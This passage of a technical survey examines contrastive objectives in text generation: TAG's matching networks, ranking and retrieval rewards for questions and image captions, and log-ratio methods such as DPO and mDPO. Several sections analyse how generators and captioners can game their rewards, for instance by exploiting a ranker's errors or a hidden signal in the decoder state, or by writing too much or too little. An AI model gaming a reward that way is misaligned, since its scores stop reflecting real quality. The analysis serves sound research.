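| RRG with the target abstract | 26.79 | 4.43 | 28.94 | 5.59 |
| TAG | 28.04 | 4.75 | 30.48 | 6.16 |
| TAG without the matching networks | 27.27 | 4.55 | 29.48 | 5.46 |
| TAG without the graph | 27.03 | 4.53 | 29.34 | 5.76 |
| TAG with an ordinary decoder | 27.45 | 4.66 | 29.64 | 5.88 |

Removing the matching networks from TAG lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.77 on TAS2 and by 1.00 on TAD. Removing the graph lowers it slightly more, and replacing the decoder lowers it slightly less. On TAD, removing the matching networks causes the largest drop in ROUGE-2 and leaves TAG below RRG. The three ROUGE-1 losses on TAS2 add up to 2.37, but TAG leads RRG by only 1.25, so the components' contributions partly overlap and the losses can't be read as shares of that lead.

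The effect is larger than the stated 95 per cent margin, which is at most 0.24 on each score. However, that margin reflects the choice of test cases, not the variation between training runs of the same model. The paper also describes the comparison inconsistently. According to the text, the versions with missing components ran on the validation data, but the score beside them for the complete TAG comes from the main comparison. If the text is right, the differences are between results on two sets of papers. With 5,000 papers in each set, this is unlikely to account for a whole point.

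The matching networks need only vectors for the papers and the text, so other generators can use them too. Chen and colleagues added them to RRG and to EMS, a summariser built around a graph of named entities and paragraphs. EMS rose from 28.78 to 29.19 on ROUGE-1, and RRG rose from 26.46 to 26.96 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared word sequence. The paper labels these results TAS2, but the starting scores match its TAD table, so the label is probably a mistake. The gains are about half those for TAG on TAD, where the same networks add 1.00 on ROUGE-1 and 0.86 on ROUGE-L. Still, improvements in three different generators make it less likely that the effect is specific to one design.

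The human study used 40 cases from TAD. Readers answered 41.1 per cent of the 68 questions correctly using TAG's paragraphs, 36.7 per cent using RRG's and 32.3 per cent using EMS's. With three readers per question, TAG's lead over RRG was about nine answers out of 204. On scales from 1 to 3, the readers also rated TAG higher than RRG for informativeness (2.49 against 2.32), coherence (2.36 against 2.29) and avoiding repetition (2.28 against 2.16).

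These results do not isolate the effect of the matching networks, because the readers did not see paragraphs from a TAG without them. The advantage could equally come from the graph or the decoder. The readers also did not rate faithfulness.

### How the scores can improve without better text

In the adversarial dialogue systems of the previous section, the classifier learns to detect generated replies and the generator learns to evade detection. TAG's generator and matching networks instead learn to lower the same loss, and they can do so by settling on a signal that does not appear in the words.

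Suppose the training summary of the Harwick ferry report is "The council has made a decision about a local service". The decoder also attends to the report as it processes this sentence, so its final state may encode that the subject is a ferry. The local network can learn to use that information. It may then give the ferry report 0.9 and a report on school meals 0.1, and the loss drops to 0.211, although the sentence fits both reports equally well. Pan and colleagues found a related fault in dialogue, where the backward model learned to rebuild sources from dull sentences, but there the clues had to be in the words themselves.

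Whether this can happen in TAG depends on how its decoder passes information along. In a standard Transformer, the design that TAG follows, information from the source becomes part of the decoder's state, so the source can be identified directly from the state. In the equations that Chen and colleagues give, however, information from the abstracts goes straight to the output layer, and the state depends only on the preceding words. A decoder built exactly like that could not leak the source, but the matching losses also would not train the attention that selects material from the abstracts. They would train the encoder and decoder to produce representations of abstracts and paragraphs that are easy to match. Under either design, the losses affect TAG's wording only indirectly, through parameters that word prediction also uses. The ROUGE gains suggest that some of the benefit reaches the generated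 text.

The matching networks probably never score TAG's own sentences. Chen and colleagues describe matching "the generated text", but in their formula the final state is at the end of the human-written paragraph. With teacher forcing, the decoder receives that paragraph's words during training. The networks therefore don't directly penalize template sentences that TAG would write by itself.

Chen and colleagues plot the local loss during training. It fluctuates and then settles, which they interpret as mutual information gradually reaching its maximum. But the curve would look the same if the networks had learned to use a signal hidden in the state. A stronger test, which the paper doesn't report, would give a separately trained scorer only the words of TAG's finished paragraphs and check whether it could pick out the cited papers.

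The losses compare cited papers with uncited ones but never compare cited papers with each other, so even a perfect matching score would not rule out two kinds of error. A description that fits every cited paper earns the full reward, and attributing one cited paper's method to another is penalized only slightly. In the peer-to-peer example, TAG described two different papers with the same phrase, "propose to use proximity information to improve the performance" of a network. The same paragraph correctly adds that earlier work did not address load balancing, a point the rival systems missed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the graph and the decoder explain this success.

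The matching losses also leave out the target paper, so they do not check the comparison between the target and earlier work. In another example, the target is an image-retrieval paper that combines several existing approaches. TAG instead generated the claim that earlier researchers "do not consider the spatial relationship between objects". This misstates the target's contribution and may also be wrong about the earlier work, since the human-written paragraph describes one of the cited methods as comparing topological arrangements. The two rival systems made different mistakes in the same place. Chen and colleagues treat the case as an error and call unfaithful output a common problem in summarisation. A paragraph with this mistake would still match image-retrieval papers far better than papers on other subjects.

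### Contrast inside a single source

Duan, Yu and colleagues also trained an extra component beside a generator in *Contrastive Attention Mechanism for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (2019), but they contrasted parts of one source instead of different sources. Their model shortens a sentence to a headline. A second branch takes the attention weights for each headline word, sets the largest to zero, and predicts the same word from the rest.

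The second branch ends in a softmin, which turns low scores into high probabilities. Training raises the correct word's probability in both branches, which lowers its score in the second. The second branch therefore gives a low probability to words that score highly on the less relevant parts of the source. Duan and colleagues first tried subtracting the second branch's log-probability, but that probability shrank so close to zero that its logarithm became minus infinity and training failed.

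The method raised ROUGE-1 from 37.87 to 38.72 on Gigaword, a collection of news sentences and headlines, and from 41.93 to 44.35 on a Chinese dataset. One headline about a badminton player changed from "hoyer completes hat-trick" to "hoyer wins men 's singles title". The result depended on which set of attention weights supplied the contrast. With a poorly chosen set, the Gigaword score was 37.85, slightly below the ordinary model's.

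Duan and colleagues also switched off the second branch when the trained model generated headlines, and ROUGE-1 on Gigaword fell back to 37.92. Training beside the branch had hardly improved the main model, and nearly all the gain came from using the branch to choose words. TAG's matching networks serve only as a training signal, so their benefit must come from what the generator learned. The two methods differ too much for one result to refute the other, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that an extra loss will improve the generator.

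Contrastive attention does not test whether a headline would suit another source. It may favour more informative words, as in the badminton example, but it does not penalise a headline that would fit many articles, as long as the headline is based on the right part of its own article.

### Related-work generation with large language models

Some systems now produce related-work sections without training a dedicated generator. The survey *AI4Research* (2025) describes systems that divide the job into stages, such as retrieving papers, extracting citations, gathering context and polishing the text. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Reference Retrieval and Related Work Generation* (2023), Shi, Gao and colleagues had already moved the contrastive objective to the component that searches for papers, and they instruction-tuned a large language model to write the text.

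*Assembling the CREW* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) places TAG among models that are hard to adapt to new subjects because they need task-specific training and annotated data. In the system it proposes, several copies of a language model share the work, and each can read a paper, pass on notes, draft or criticise. Reinforcement learning trains a small network to choose the next action and leaves the language model unchanged. The rewards are based mainly on similarity to the human-written section.

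Dang and colleagues measured what share of the generated citations pointed to papers in the database. The share was zero for PRIMERA, an older sequence-to-sequence model, and 48.6 per cent for GPT-4o with all the documents in one prompt. GPT-4o with a retrieval step reached 96.4 per cent, and the new system reached 99.3 per cent while using about 54 times as many tokens. This measure does not show whether the sentences about the cited papers are correct.

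Choosing the right papers is harder. In *RWGBench*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write related-work sections for 100 conference papers, with 1.09 million candidate papers to search. Using retrieval by meaning and a standard prompt, it cited 17.5 per cent of the papers that the human authors had cited, compared with 97.1 per cent when it was given their list. Many of the other papers it cited after searching were on the right subject, so a low figure does not always mean a poor choice.

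Having the right list did not make the sentences accurate. Xie and colleagues used an entailment classifier to compare each citing sentence with the cited paper's abstract, scoring support as 1, contradiction as 0, and neither as 0.5. With the authors' list, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.554, while the human-written sections averaged 0.866. The benchmark includes a method named after TAG, but it consists of a prompt that asks for keyphrases and a comparison with the target paper. It involves no contrastive training, so its results are not evidence about the matching networks.

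Fluency is now a poor guide to these faults. A language model judge gave a writing score of 0.720 to sections GPT-5.5 wrote without seeing any papers, and 0.525 to the human-written sections.

Chen and colleagues found that RRG's output lacked comparisons between papers, but this problem has largely disappeared. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation*, tested four language models in detail, and every section contained a statement positioning the new paper among earlier ones. The models had the most difficulty describing cited papers faithfully. The best model, o3-mini, described all its cited papers faithfully in only 20 per cent of first drafts, and it failed more often after feedback.

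This standard is strict because a draft fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. The papers in the study cited 13.5 others on average, so if errors were independent, a pass rate of 20 per cent would mean that about 89 per cent of citations were faithful. The automatic judge can also make errors. Şahinuç and colleagues selected it using 50 cases, some of which paired a citing sentence with the wrong paper, and the best candidate, GPT-4o, classified 82 per cent correctly. A judge that wrongly rejected one faithful citation in ten would fail about three-quarters of drafts with only faithful citations.

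## Rewards from ranking relevant and irrelevant documents

A ranking reward treats a finished text as a search query. A separate program orders a pool of documents by how well they match the text, and the reward is higher when the text's own sources rank near the top. TAG's matching networks compared internal vectors, which could hold information missing from the words. A ranker receives only the words, so information that exists only in the generator's internal state cannot raise a vague sentence's score.

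*Unsupervised Common Question Generation from Multiple Documents using Reinforced Contrastive Coordinator* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) applied this idea to web search. A vague query such as "planet Jupiter" returns documents on several subtopics, and a search engine could help by offering a clarifying question for each one, such as "how many moons does Jupiter have?" The system receives ten documents on one subtopic, the positive set, and ten on a similar subtopic, the negative set. It has to write a question that the positive set answers better than the negative set does. In one case, the positive documents came from a search for the number of Saturn's moons and the negative ones from a search for the number of Uranus's moons. "How many moons does the planet have?" would fail here because it suits both sets equally well.

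Nobody has written example questions for such pairs of sets, so the system has no reference text to imitate, and the training signal has to come from the documents themselves.

### How the system chooses each word

The system builds on the small version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned it to write a question from a single document and then froze it. At each step, the model processes each of the 20 documents separately, followed by the question so far, and produces a set of next-word probabilities for each. The simplest way to combine these sets is to average those from the ten positive documents and ignore those from the negative ones. An earlier system from the same group worked this way, and a GPT-2 version of it is the baseline.

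The new component is the coordinator, a small Transformer with two layers. It receives GPT-2's internal state for each document, labelled as positive or negative. It produces a weight for every document, so that documents off the main topic can count for less, and a number η for the negative set as a whole. The probability of the next word is then

p(word) = [P(word) − η N(word)]⁺ / C

P is the weighted average over the positive documents and N the weighted average over the negative ones. The ⁺ sign sets negative results to zero, and C rescales the results so that they sum to one. Cho and colleagues restricted η to the range from −1 to 0.5, so the coordinator can subtract at most half of N or add up to all of it.

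Suppose the positive documents are about mountain bikes, the negative ones are about road bikes, and the question so far is "what is a good". With η at its upper limit, the step works out as follows:

| Next word | Positive set | Negative set | After subtracting half | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "price" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "mountain" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

Averaging over the positive set alone would choose "price", which leads to a question that fits either set. After the subtraction, "mountain" is more than twice as probable as "price". The last column assumes that no other word's value falls below zero, in which case the remaining probabilities add up to 0.5 and rescaling doubles them.

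The limit on η keeps the output readable. When the coordinator subtracts, no word can have more than twice its probability under the positive set, so a word that makes no sense in context stays improbable. Pointwise mutual information has no such limit, which is why it ranked the garbled Harwick string first. A word that is equally probable under both sets keeps its probability, apart from small changes when other words drop to zero. In the examples that Cho and colleagues plotted, the coordinator subtracted more of the negative set as the question went on, but added it for common words such as "of".

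### The reward and the regulariser

Cho and colleagues scored each finished question with an existing BERT-based ranker, already trained to recognise which documents answer which queries. The ranker gives each of the 20 documents a score between 0 and 1 for the question, and the reward is the share of positive documents among the ten highest-scoring ones. If eight of the ten are positive, the reward is 0.8.

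A ranking changes in jumps and provides no gradient, so the system learns by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. Training makes the words of a question more probable if the question's reward is above a baseline, and less probable if it is below. The baseline is the reward for the search query that originally returned the positive documents. If that query's reward is 0.7, a question with a reward of 0.8 counts as 0.1 better.

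This training updates only the coordinator and leaves GPT-2 frozen. Cho and colleagues found that training the whole generator by reinforcement learning gave very noisy results, and they did not want a single reward score to control the language model. Freezing GPT-2 also makes the ranker harder to exploit, because the coordinator can only recombine GPT-2's predictions from real documents.

However, the reward depends only on the order of the documents. If every positive document scores 0.02 and every negative one 0.01, the reward is a perfect 1, even though the ranker's scores imply that none of the documents answers the question. Whether the question is answerable depends mostly on the frozen generator.

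One reward for a whole question also gives little guidance about individual words. Cho and colleagues therefore added a regulariser, an extra loss calculated at every step. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. D_pos is the total divergence between the coordinator's distribution and those of the positive documents, and D_neg is the same total for the negative documents. Training lowers D_pos − D_neg, which moves the output closer to the positive set and further from the negative set.

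Because D_neg can grow without limit, the push needs a stopping rule. Cho and colleagues explain that the push should end once the output is far enough from the negative set, and sooner if the two sets are similar. They measure this similarity, ν, by comparing the sets' average next-word distributions. A rule that fits this explanation keeps the regulariser on while ν × D_neg is below D_pos. If D_pos is 2, the regulariser switches off when D_neg reaches 2.5 for a ν of 0.8, or about 2 for nearly identical sets.

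The formula in the paper reverses the inequality, switching the regulariser on only when ν × D_neg is above D_pos. The regulariser would then do nothing while the output is close to the negative set, and would push without limit once the output is far away. This is probably a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about which rule the experiments used. In either version the switch applies to the whole difference, so turning the regulariser off also stops the pull towards the positive set.

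### Results on search queries

The data come from MS-MARCO, which contains about a million Bing queries with ten documents each. Cho and colleagues looked for pairs of queries with a similarity between 0.7 and 0.85, which are related but not paraphrases. Either query's documents can serve as the positive set, so each pair gives two cases. Of 346,215 cases, they used 100,000 for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing.

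The main measure is mean average precision, which is higher when the positive documents are nearer the top of the ranking. Cho and colleagues calculated it for the 20 documents and for a larger pool of 100, which they filled with difficult documents from a keyword search. BLEU-4 compares each question with the original query by counting shared sequences of up to four words.

| System | Precision, 20 documents | Precision, larger pool | BLEU-4 |
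|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging over the positive set | 0.713 | 0.245 | 0.139 |
| Coordinator with regulariser only | 0.751 | 0.258 | 0.193 |
| Coordinator with ranking reward only | 0.753 | 0.256 | 0.234 |
| Coordinator with both | 0.767 | 0.265 | 0.262 |
| Original queries | 0.759 | 0.292 | – |

Among the 20 documents, the full method does slightly better than the original queries. In the larger pool, it closes less than half the gap between plain averaging and the original queries. This is expected of a system that learned to separate a subtopic from one particular alternative, because a question that matches documents about Saturn's moons but not Uranus's can still match many other documents about Saturn.

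The ranker that provides the reward also scores both tests, since Cho and colleagues treat it as the "oracle" for evaluation. One of their other measures, the share of positive documents among the top ten, is identical to the reward. On that measure, the full method raises the average from 7.6 documents to 8.0, which matches the original queries. A system that had learned to exploit the ranker's errors could produce the same improvement. The larger pool doesn't rule this out, because the ranker is still the same.

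Two other results suggest that most of the gain is real. The version with only the regulariser never receives a reward from the ranker, yet it achieves 0.038 of the total 0.054 gain among the 20 documents. BLEU-4, which does not involve the ranker, nearly doubles under the full method. But BLEU is a crude check for this task. On its single-word version, the query for the *negative* set scores 0.449 against the query for the positive set, only slightly below the 0.457 for plain averaging.

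Cho and colleagues also asked people to judge the questions. In one test, three judges each read one positive document and chose between two questions. They saw no negative documents, so their preferences cannot show whether a question separates the two sets. In a second test, judges compared a question with documents from both sets, which is closer to the system's purpose.

### Extra information or better training?

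Plain averaging never receives the negative documents, while the coordinator receives them in both training and use. The comparison therefore can't separate any effect of the new training from that of the negative documents, which might help any system write better questions by indicating what to avoid.

In an appendix experiment, Cho and colleagues applied the reward and the regulariser to a coordinator that does not mix in the negative set's predictions when it writes, which helps to separate the effect of these objectives from that of the mixing. Its mean average precision was 0.717 among the 20 documents and 0.246 in the larger pool, almost the same as for plain averaging. The matching version with the negative predictions scored 0.765 and 0.262, so more than nine-tenths of its gain over plain averaging disappears without them.

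The negative documents thus matter mainly as an input during writing. Ranking rewards may still be useful as a training signal. In this experiment, a coordinator without the negative predictions can do little except reweight ten frozen distributions, and a generator with trainable parameters might learn more from the same reward. The paper also omits the opposite comparison, an untrained system that subtracts a fixed share of the negative set's average. If that system scored close to 0.767, the reward and the regulariser would be largely unnecessary.

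This dependence is acceptable in a search engine, which has the documents for the other subtopics, but it would be a problem for a summariser that receives one article and nothing to compare it with.

### Retrieval rewards for image captions

Work on image captions has tested whether a generator can learn to be specific from a ranking reward without receiving the negative sources. The reward uses self-retrieval as a training signal instead of a measure. In an early version, *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018), a captioner writes a caption for one image in a batch, and a retrieval network scores the caption against every image in that batch. The loss compares the score for the right image with the highest score for any other, and falls to zero once the right image leads by a set margin. The captioner learns from this loss by reinforcement learning, together with a reward for similarity to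 human captions. It receives only its own image, so any improvement has to come from training.

Later systems replaced the purpose-built retrieval network with CLIP, which was trained on a huge number of web images and texts to score how well an image and a text match. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, from 2022, uses the score for the right image directly as the reward, which removes the need for human captions. The method also fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder to improve grammar. This suggests that the original score did not penalise ungrammatical captions enough, so a captioner could raise its reward with a string of matching words.

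In *Cross Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023), Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues tested whether a retrieval reward helps human readers. They fine-tuned a captioner called ClipCap so that an off-the-shelf retriever could pick out the right image from a set of candidates using its captions. The new captions were slightly less similar to human captions than the original captioner's when training and test images came from the same collection, but more similar on other collections.

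People then used the captions to pick out a target image from a set that also contained its nine nearest neighbours in the collection. Dessì and colleagues excluded sets with almost identical images, according to the paper's appendix. The fine-tuned captions helped people more than the original captioner's did, and even more than the captions that came with the images. This is stronger evidence than the search results of Cho and colleagues because the people had no part in the reward, so a caption that only exploited the retriever's errors would not have helped them.

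A caption can help someone find an image and still contain mistakes. Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024), in *No Detail Left Behind*, found that fine-tuning on a self-retrieval reward tends to make captions less faithful and can even cause hallucination. This can happen because a false detail doesn't lower the reward if the rest of the caption already singles out the image, just as the wrong month in the Harwick sentence could go unnoticed. Gaur and colleagues responded by improving the likelihood training that comes before the reward and introducing the retrieval task according to a curriculum.

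### Captioning with similar images in view

Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Reference-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Contrastive Rewards*, object to retrieval rewards for a different reason. The retrieval model compares the image with distractors, but the captioner is never given them, so it may not learn from the reward which details to mention. Someone describing a bathroom so that it stands out would likewise need to know whether the other bathrooms have towels.

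Mao and colleagues' captioner receives five reference images along with the target. Earlier work had already used such groups, but they found them too easy. If the target is a bathroom with a towel and none of the reference bathrooms has one, the captioner can write "a bathroom with a towel" without considering the references. To build harder groups, they used CLIP to find 500 candidates and ranked these by how many objects and attributes their human captions shared with the target's. They skipped the top two, which may be too similar to the target to distinguish from it, and used the next five. The average number of shared objects and attributes per group rose from about 3.8 to 5.0.

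For each region of the target image, the captioner, TransDIC, finds the most similar region in each reference image. It compares these regions before writing, so a red couch can stand out against white ones. A second version, TransDIC++, adds a contrastive reward. The system writes one caption with the reference images intact and another with some or all of them hidden. If the first caption does not score higher than the second by a set margin, the system receives a penalty. The score combines BLEU and CIDEr, which both measure overlap with human captions.

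No retrieval takes place, and the target image stays the same in both cases. The reward encourages the captioner to use the reference images well, but it doesn't measure whether a reader could tell the target from them. The people who wrote the human captions also didn't see each image's references, so their captions may leave out the details that would distinguish it.

To measure distinctiveness, Mao and colleagues created DisCIDEr, a version of CIDEr that gives less weight to phrases common in the reference images' captions.

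| System | COCO-DIC | Flickr30K-DIC |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system with reference images (GdisCap) | 96.6 | 41.2 |
| TransDIC | 102.2 | 41.4 |
| TransDIC++ (with the contrastive reward) | 102.4 | 44.4 |

An ordinary Transformer captioner without reference images scores 98.7 on COCO images, so giving the captioner the references adds 3.5 points, while the contrastive reward adds only 0.2. The reward adds more in other tests. It adds 3.0 points on Flickr30K-DIC and raises GdisCap from 96.6 to 98.1 on COCO-DIC. Its value therefore seems to depend on the captioner and the data. The first comparison, on COCO-DIC, resembles the result of Cho and colleagues in that most of the gain comes from access to the comparison material.

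It is uncertain how well DisCIDEr reflects expert judgment. Five experts compared captions from TransDIC and the ordinary Transformer for 100 images. DisCIDEr matched the majority's judgment for 64 images and CIDEr for 58, while guessing would match about 50. The six-image difference between DisCIDEr and CIDEr could easily be chance.

### Retrieval rewards since 2025

Newer models still often produce generic captions. In *Cross-modal Identity Mapping*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) had several vision-language models describe photographs of cats and dogs in detail, then had a language model identify each animal from its description. Using Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, the language model identified the species every time but the breed in only 40.5 per cent of cases. Using InternVL3-8B's, it identified the breed in 19.3 per cent.

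As a remedy, Jia and colleagues relax the retrieval test by no longer requiring a caption to retrieve its own image. They instead use the caption to search a large collection of captioned images, and base the reward on the five images whose captions match best. They treat these images' resemblance to the source as a sign of accuracy and their resemblance to each other as a sign of detail, and the reward has a part for each. For each image the model writes five captions, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

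On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the part of the reward that compares the retrieved images with the source raised accuracy on questions about relations between objects by 17.4 points when used alone. The part that measures how closely the retrieved images resemble each other raised it by 0.9 points when used alone. This second part doesn't involve the source, so a detailed description of the wrong breed could score as well as one of the right breed. Using both parts worked best, raising accuracy by 20.4 points.

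The evaluation, which is separate from the reward, compares the objects, attributes and relations in generated captions with those in human captions. On DOCCI500, a set of 500 images, the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned 67.0 per cent of the objects in the human captions, up from 55.0, but the share of its own objects that matched the human captions fell from 84.6 to 79.3 per cent. This second share fell in eight of twelve comparisons across six models and two test sets, although the corresponding share for attributes usually rose. Some of the extra objects may be in the images but missing from the human captions, so the decline does not directly measure hallucination.

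In *Re3Cap*, later work from the same group, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) found another side effect of the retrieval reward. They drew many captions per image and kept the one with the highest BLEU-4 score. The model trained on the reward did well with a single caption but fell behind the model trained without it as the number of captions grew. The reward had made good captions more frequent but reduced variety, so a large sample was less likely to include a still better one.

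Re3Cap tries to restore variety by using retrieval to advise the model on how to revise a draft caption. It searches with the image and, separately, with the draft. Content found only in the image's results suggests an omission, while content found only in the caption's results suggests a hallucination. The model rewrites the draft using this advice and is then trained to produce the better caption from the image alone. On one benchmark, this improved scores for relations between objects by an average of 8.64 per cent over training with the usual rewards. But the advice consists of descriptions that several similar images share, so it may favour typical content over the details that set an image apart.

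*Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) trains the captioner together with its scorer, a "listener" network that has to identify the image from the caption. Joint training lets the listener adapt to more precise captions, but the two networks could also come to use words in ways that human readers don't. A fixed retriever, like the one Dessì and colleagues used, cannot adapt in this way.

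*CapRL* (2025) replaces ranking with question answering. It reports that captioners trained on scores from reward models learned to exploit them by writing too much or too little. In its method, a language model sees only the caption and answers questions about the image, such as the colour of a frisbee. The captioner's reward depends on whether the answers are correct. A generic caption does poorly because it lacks the answers. A false detail lowers the reward only if a question asks about it, much as a false detail in retrieval lowers the reward only if a distractor makes it matter.

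*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) returns to internal representations, training the captioner to align its representation of an image with that of a frozen image network, which already captures how similar images are to one another. This avoids running a search for every caption, but it brings back the weakness of TAG's matching networks, since a representation can contain details that the caption leaves out.

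## Comparing the model's own probabilities under two sources

The generator's own probabilities can take the place of a matching network, ranker or retriever. Methods of this kind usually measure them against a frozen reference model, often a copy of the generator from before this stage of training. The score is the log-ratio

s(x, y) = log p(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x)

where p is the model in training and p_ref is the reference model. The log-ratio is positive if training has made text y more probable given source x, and negative if training has made it less probable. When training starts from a copy of the reference model, it is zero for every source and every text.

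### Captions above and below a baseline

Dai and Lin used this log-ratio in 2017 to make image captions more distinctive. Their training data contain matched pairs, each an image with its own human caption, and an equal number of mismatched pairs, each an image with a caption drawn at random from another image. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the log-ratio into a number between 0 and 1. For a matched caption y and a mismatched caption y′, the loss is

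L = − log σ(s(x, y)) − log [1 − σ(s(x, y′))]

Training therefore raises the matched caption above its probability under the reference model and pushes the mismatched one below.

This has the same form as TAG's matching losses, with the log-ratio in place of a network's score. The gradient again shrinks as the pairs separate. At the matched caption, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.1 once the caption is nine times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model. Training can therefore concentrate on pairs that are not yet separated. Dai and Lin had first tried the plain difference between the two models' probabilities. That difference risks numerical problems, because caption probabilities are around one in a hundred million, and it gives easy and hard pairs the same weight.

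A generator can separate matched from mismatched captions by making every caption improbable and the mismatched ones more so, which damages quality. The first term of the loss penalises this by comparing the generator with a reference model that has already learned to write competent captions through likelihood training. The generator has to keep human captions at least as probable as the reference model does.

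An ablation on the COCO image collection tested the two terms separately and together. The starting model had a CIDEr score of 1.042. Training with only the matched term raised this to 1.059, training with only the mismatched term cut it to 0.603, and training with both raised it to 1.142. Captions of different images share most of their common words and phrases, so the mismatched term alone probably hurt the score by lowering the probability of ordinary English as well as that of other images' captions.

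Two older methods for encouraging distinctive captions did worse in the same test. An adversarial network scored 0.700. Introspective learning, which swaps the image instead of the caption and uses the model in training as its own reference, scored 1.004. Dai and Lin credit their advantage to a fixed reference, but the two methods also differed in their mismatched pairs, which stayed fixed in introspective learning and changed during training in Dai and Lin's method.

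A better reference model helps too. An older captioner's score rose from 0.882 to 0.905 with a copy of itself as the reference and to 0.956 with a stronger captioner. Replacing the reference with the newly trained model and training again brought no further gain.

On the official COCO test, CIDEr rose from 1.004 to 1.029. The gain in distinctiveness was small in absolute terms. In the self-retrieval test, the number of captions for which the model ranked the right image first rose from 5 to 16 out of 5,000 (0.10 to 0.32 per cent), where chance would give one. The share with the right image in the top 500 rose from 78.5 to 81.0 per cent. Because each model ranks the images itself, part of the gain may come from better ranking rather than better captions.

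### Preference optimisation that ignores the source

The same log-ratio is at the centre of DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from a standard goal in reinforcement learning: earn a high reward r(x, y) without moving far from the reference model, with a constant β setting the price of moving. The best model for this goal is

p(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

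where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β s(x, y) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impossible to calculate in practice, since it runs over every possible response. DPO avoids it by comparing two responses to the same source, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. A standard model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability of preferring y_w at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both rewards contain the same Z(x), which cancels, and the loss is

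L_DPO = − log σ(β s(x, y_w) − β s(x, y_l))

In ordinary DPO, the reference model receives the same source as the model in training, so the log-ratio measures how far training has moved the model rather than how much the text depends on the source. A model can therefore lower the loss through tone or length without using the source. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) derives a version that replaces the reference model with a fixed distribution ζ(y) that does not involve the source. If ζ(y) is the average probability p(y), the log-ratio becomes the pointwise mutual information between the source and the text.

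Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, found signs of this in models that take both images and text. They trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, each with an image and a question, then repeated the training without the images. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers to questions about images from 0 to 6, the model trained without images scored about the same or slightly better. They call this "unconditional preference". Ordinary DPO with images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so removing the images could undo only a small gain. Still, the model could learn whatever DPO taught it in this experiment from the text alone.

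### Keeping the response and swapping the image

Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which the response stays the same and only the image changes. The second image x′ is a cropped version of the original that lacks much of its content. The conditional loss is

L_cond = − log σ(β s(x, y_w) − β s(x′, y_w))

Style cannot lower this loss by itself, because the text is identical on both sides. Written out, the difference between the log-ratios is

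[log p(y_w|x) − log p(y_w|x′)] − [log p_ref(y_w|x) − log p_ref(y_w|x′)]

The first bracket is the log-odds that the text came from x rather than x′, and the second is the same quantity under the reference model. The loss therefore rewards an increase in these odds from the start of training, whatever their initial value.

As a result, training at first pushes as strongly on a text that already identifies its source as on one that does not. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.1, so σ reaches 0.9 only when the difference has grown by about 22 nats, or 0.22 nats per token for a 100-token response. A retrieval reward, by contrast, stops rising once the right source is ranked first.

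The conditional loss would also make a generic sentence such as "The council has made a decision about a local service" less probable under the second of two council reports, even though it is equally true of both. The effect should be milder in mDPO, because a damaged copy of an image supports less of the response than the original does.

Like DPO, the conditional loss depends only on a difference between log-probabilities, which can grow even as both fall. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's probability from 0.45 to 0.09 under the good source and from 0.05 to 0.005 under the poor one. The ratio of the two probabilities doubles from 9 to 18, but the response is now only a fifth as probable under the good source as it was before.

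An anchor penalises this fall:

L_anchor = − log σ(β s(x, y_w) − δ)

Wang and colleagues set δ to 0, so the anchor favours a probability above the reference model's. In the example, with β at 0.1, the conditional loss falls by 0.034 but the anchor loss rises by 0.084, so the change now increases their sum. With δ at 0 and β at 1, the anchor is the same as the matched term in Dai and Lin's loss. The full mDPO objective is the sum of the DPO, conditional and anchor losses.

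The problem that the anchor addresses also occurs in text-only models. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, notes that DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses, especially when the two responses in a pair are nearly the same. This includes pairs that differ in one fact, such as 3 March versus 3 May. The Bielik developers used DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the model being trained gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference model does.

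### What mDPO changed

Wang and colleagues tested mDPO on Bunny and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5. Object HalBench and AMBER compare the objects in a description with a list of the objects in the image. The first two columns give the percentage of responses that mention at least one object not in the image, and the third gives the percentage of listed objects that the responses mention.

| Model | Invented objects, Object HalBench | Invented objects, AMBER | Objects covered, AMBER | MMHalBench score |
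|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny (3B) | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 2.11 |
| Bunny with DPO | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 | 2.28 |
| Bunny with mDPO | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 | 2.96 |
| LLaVA (7B) | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 | 2.19 |
| LLaVA with DPO | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 | 2.14 |
| LLaVA with mDPO | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 | 2.39 |

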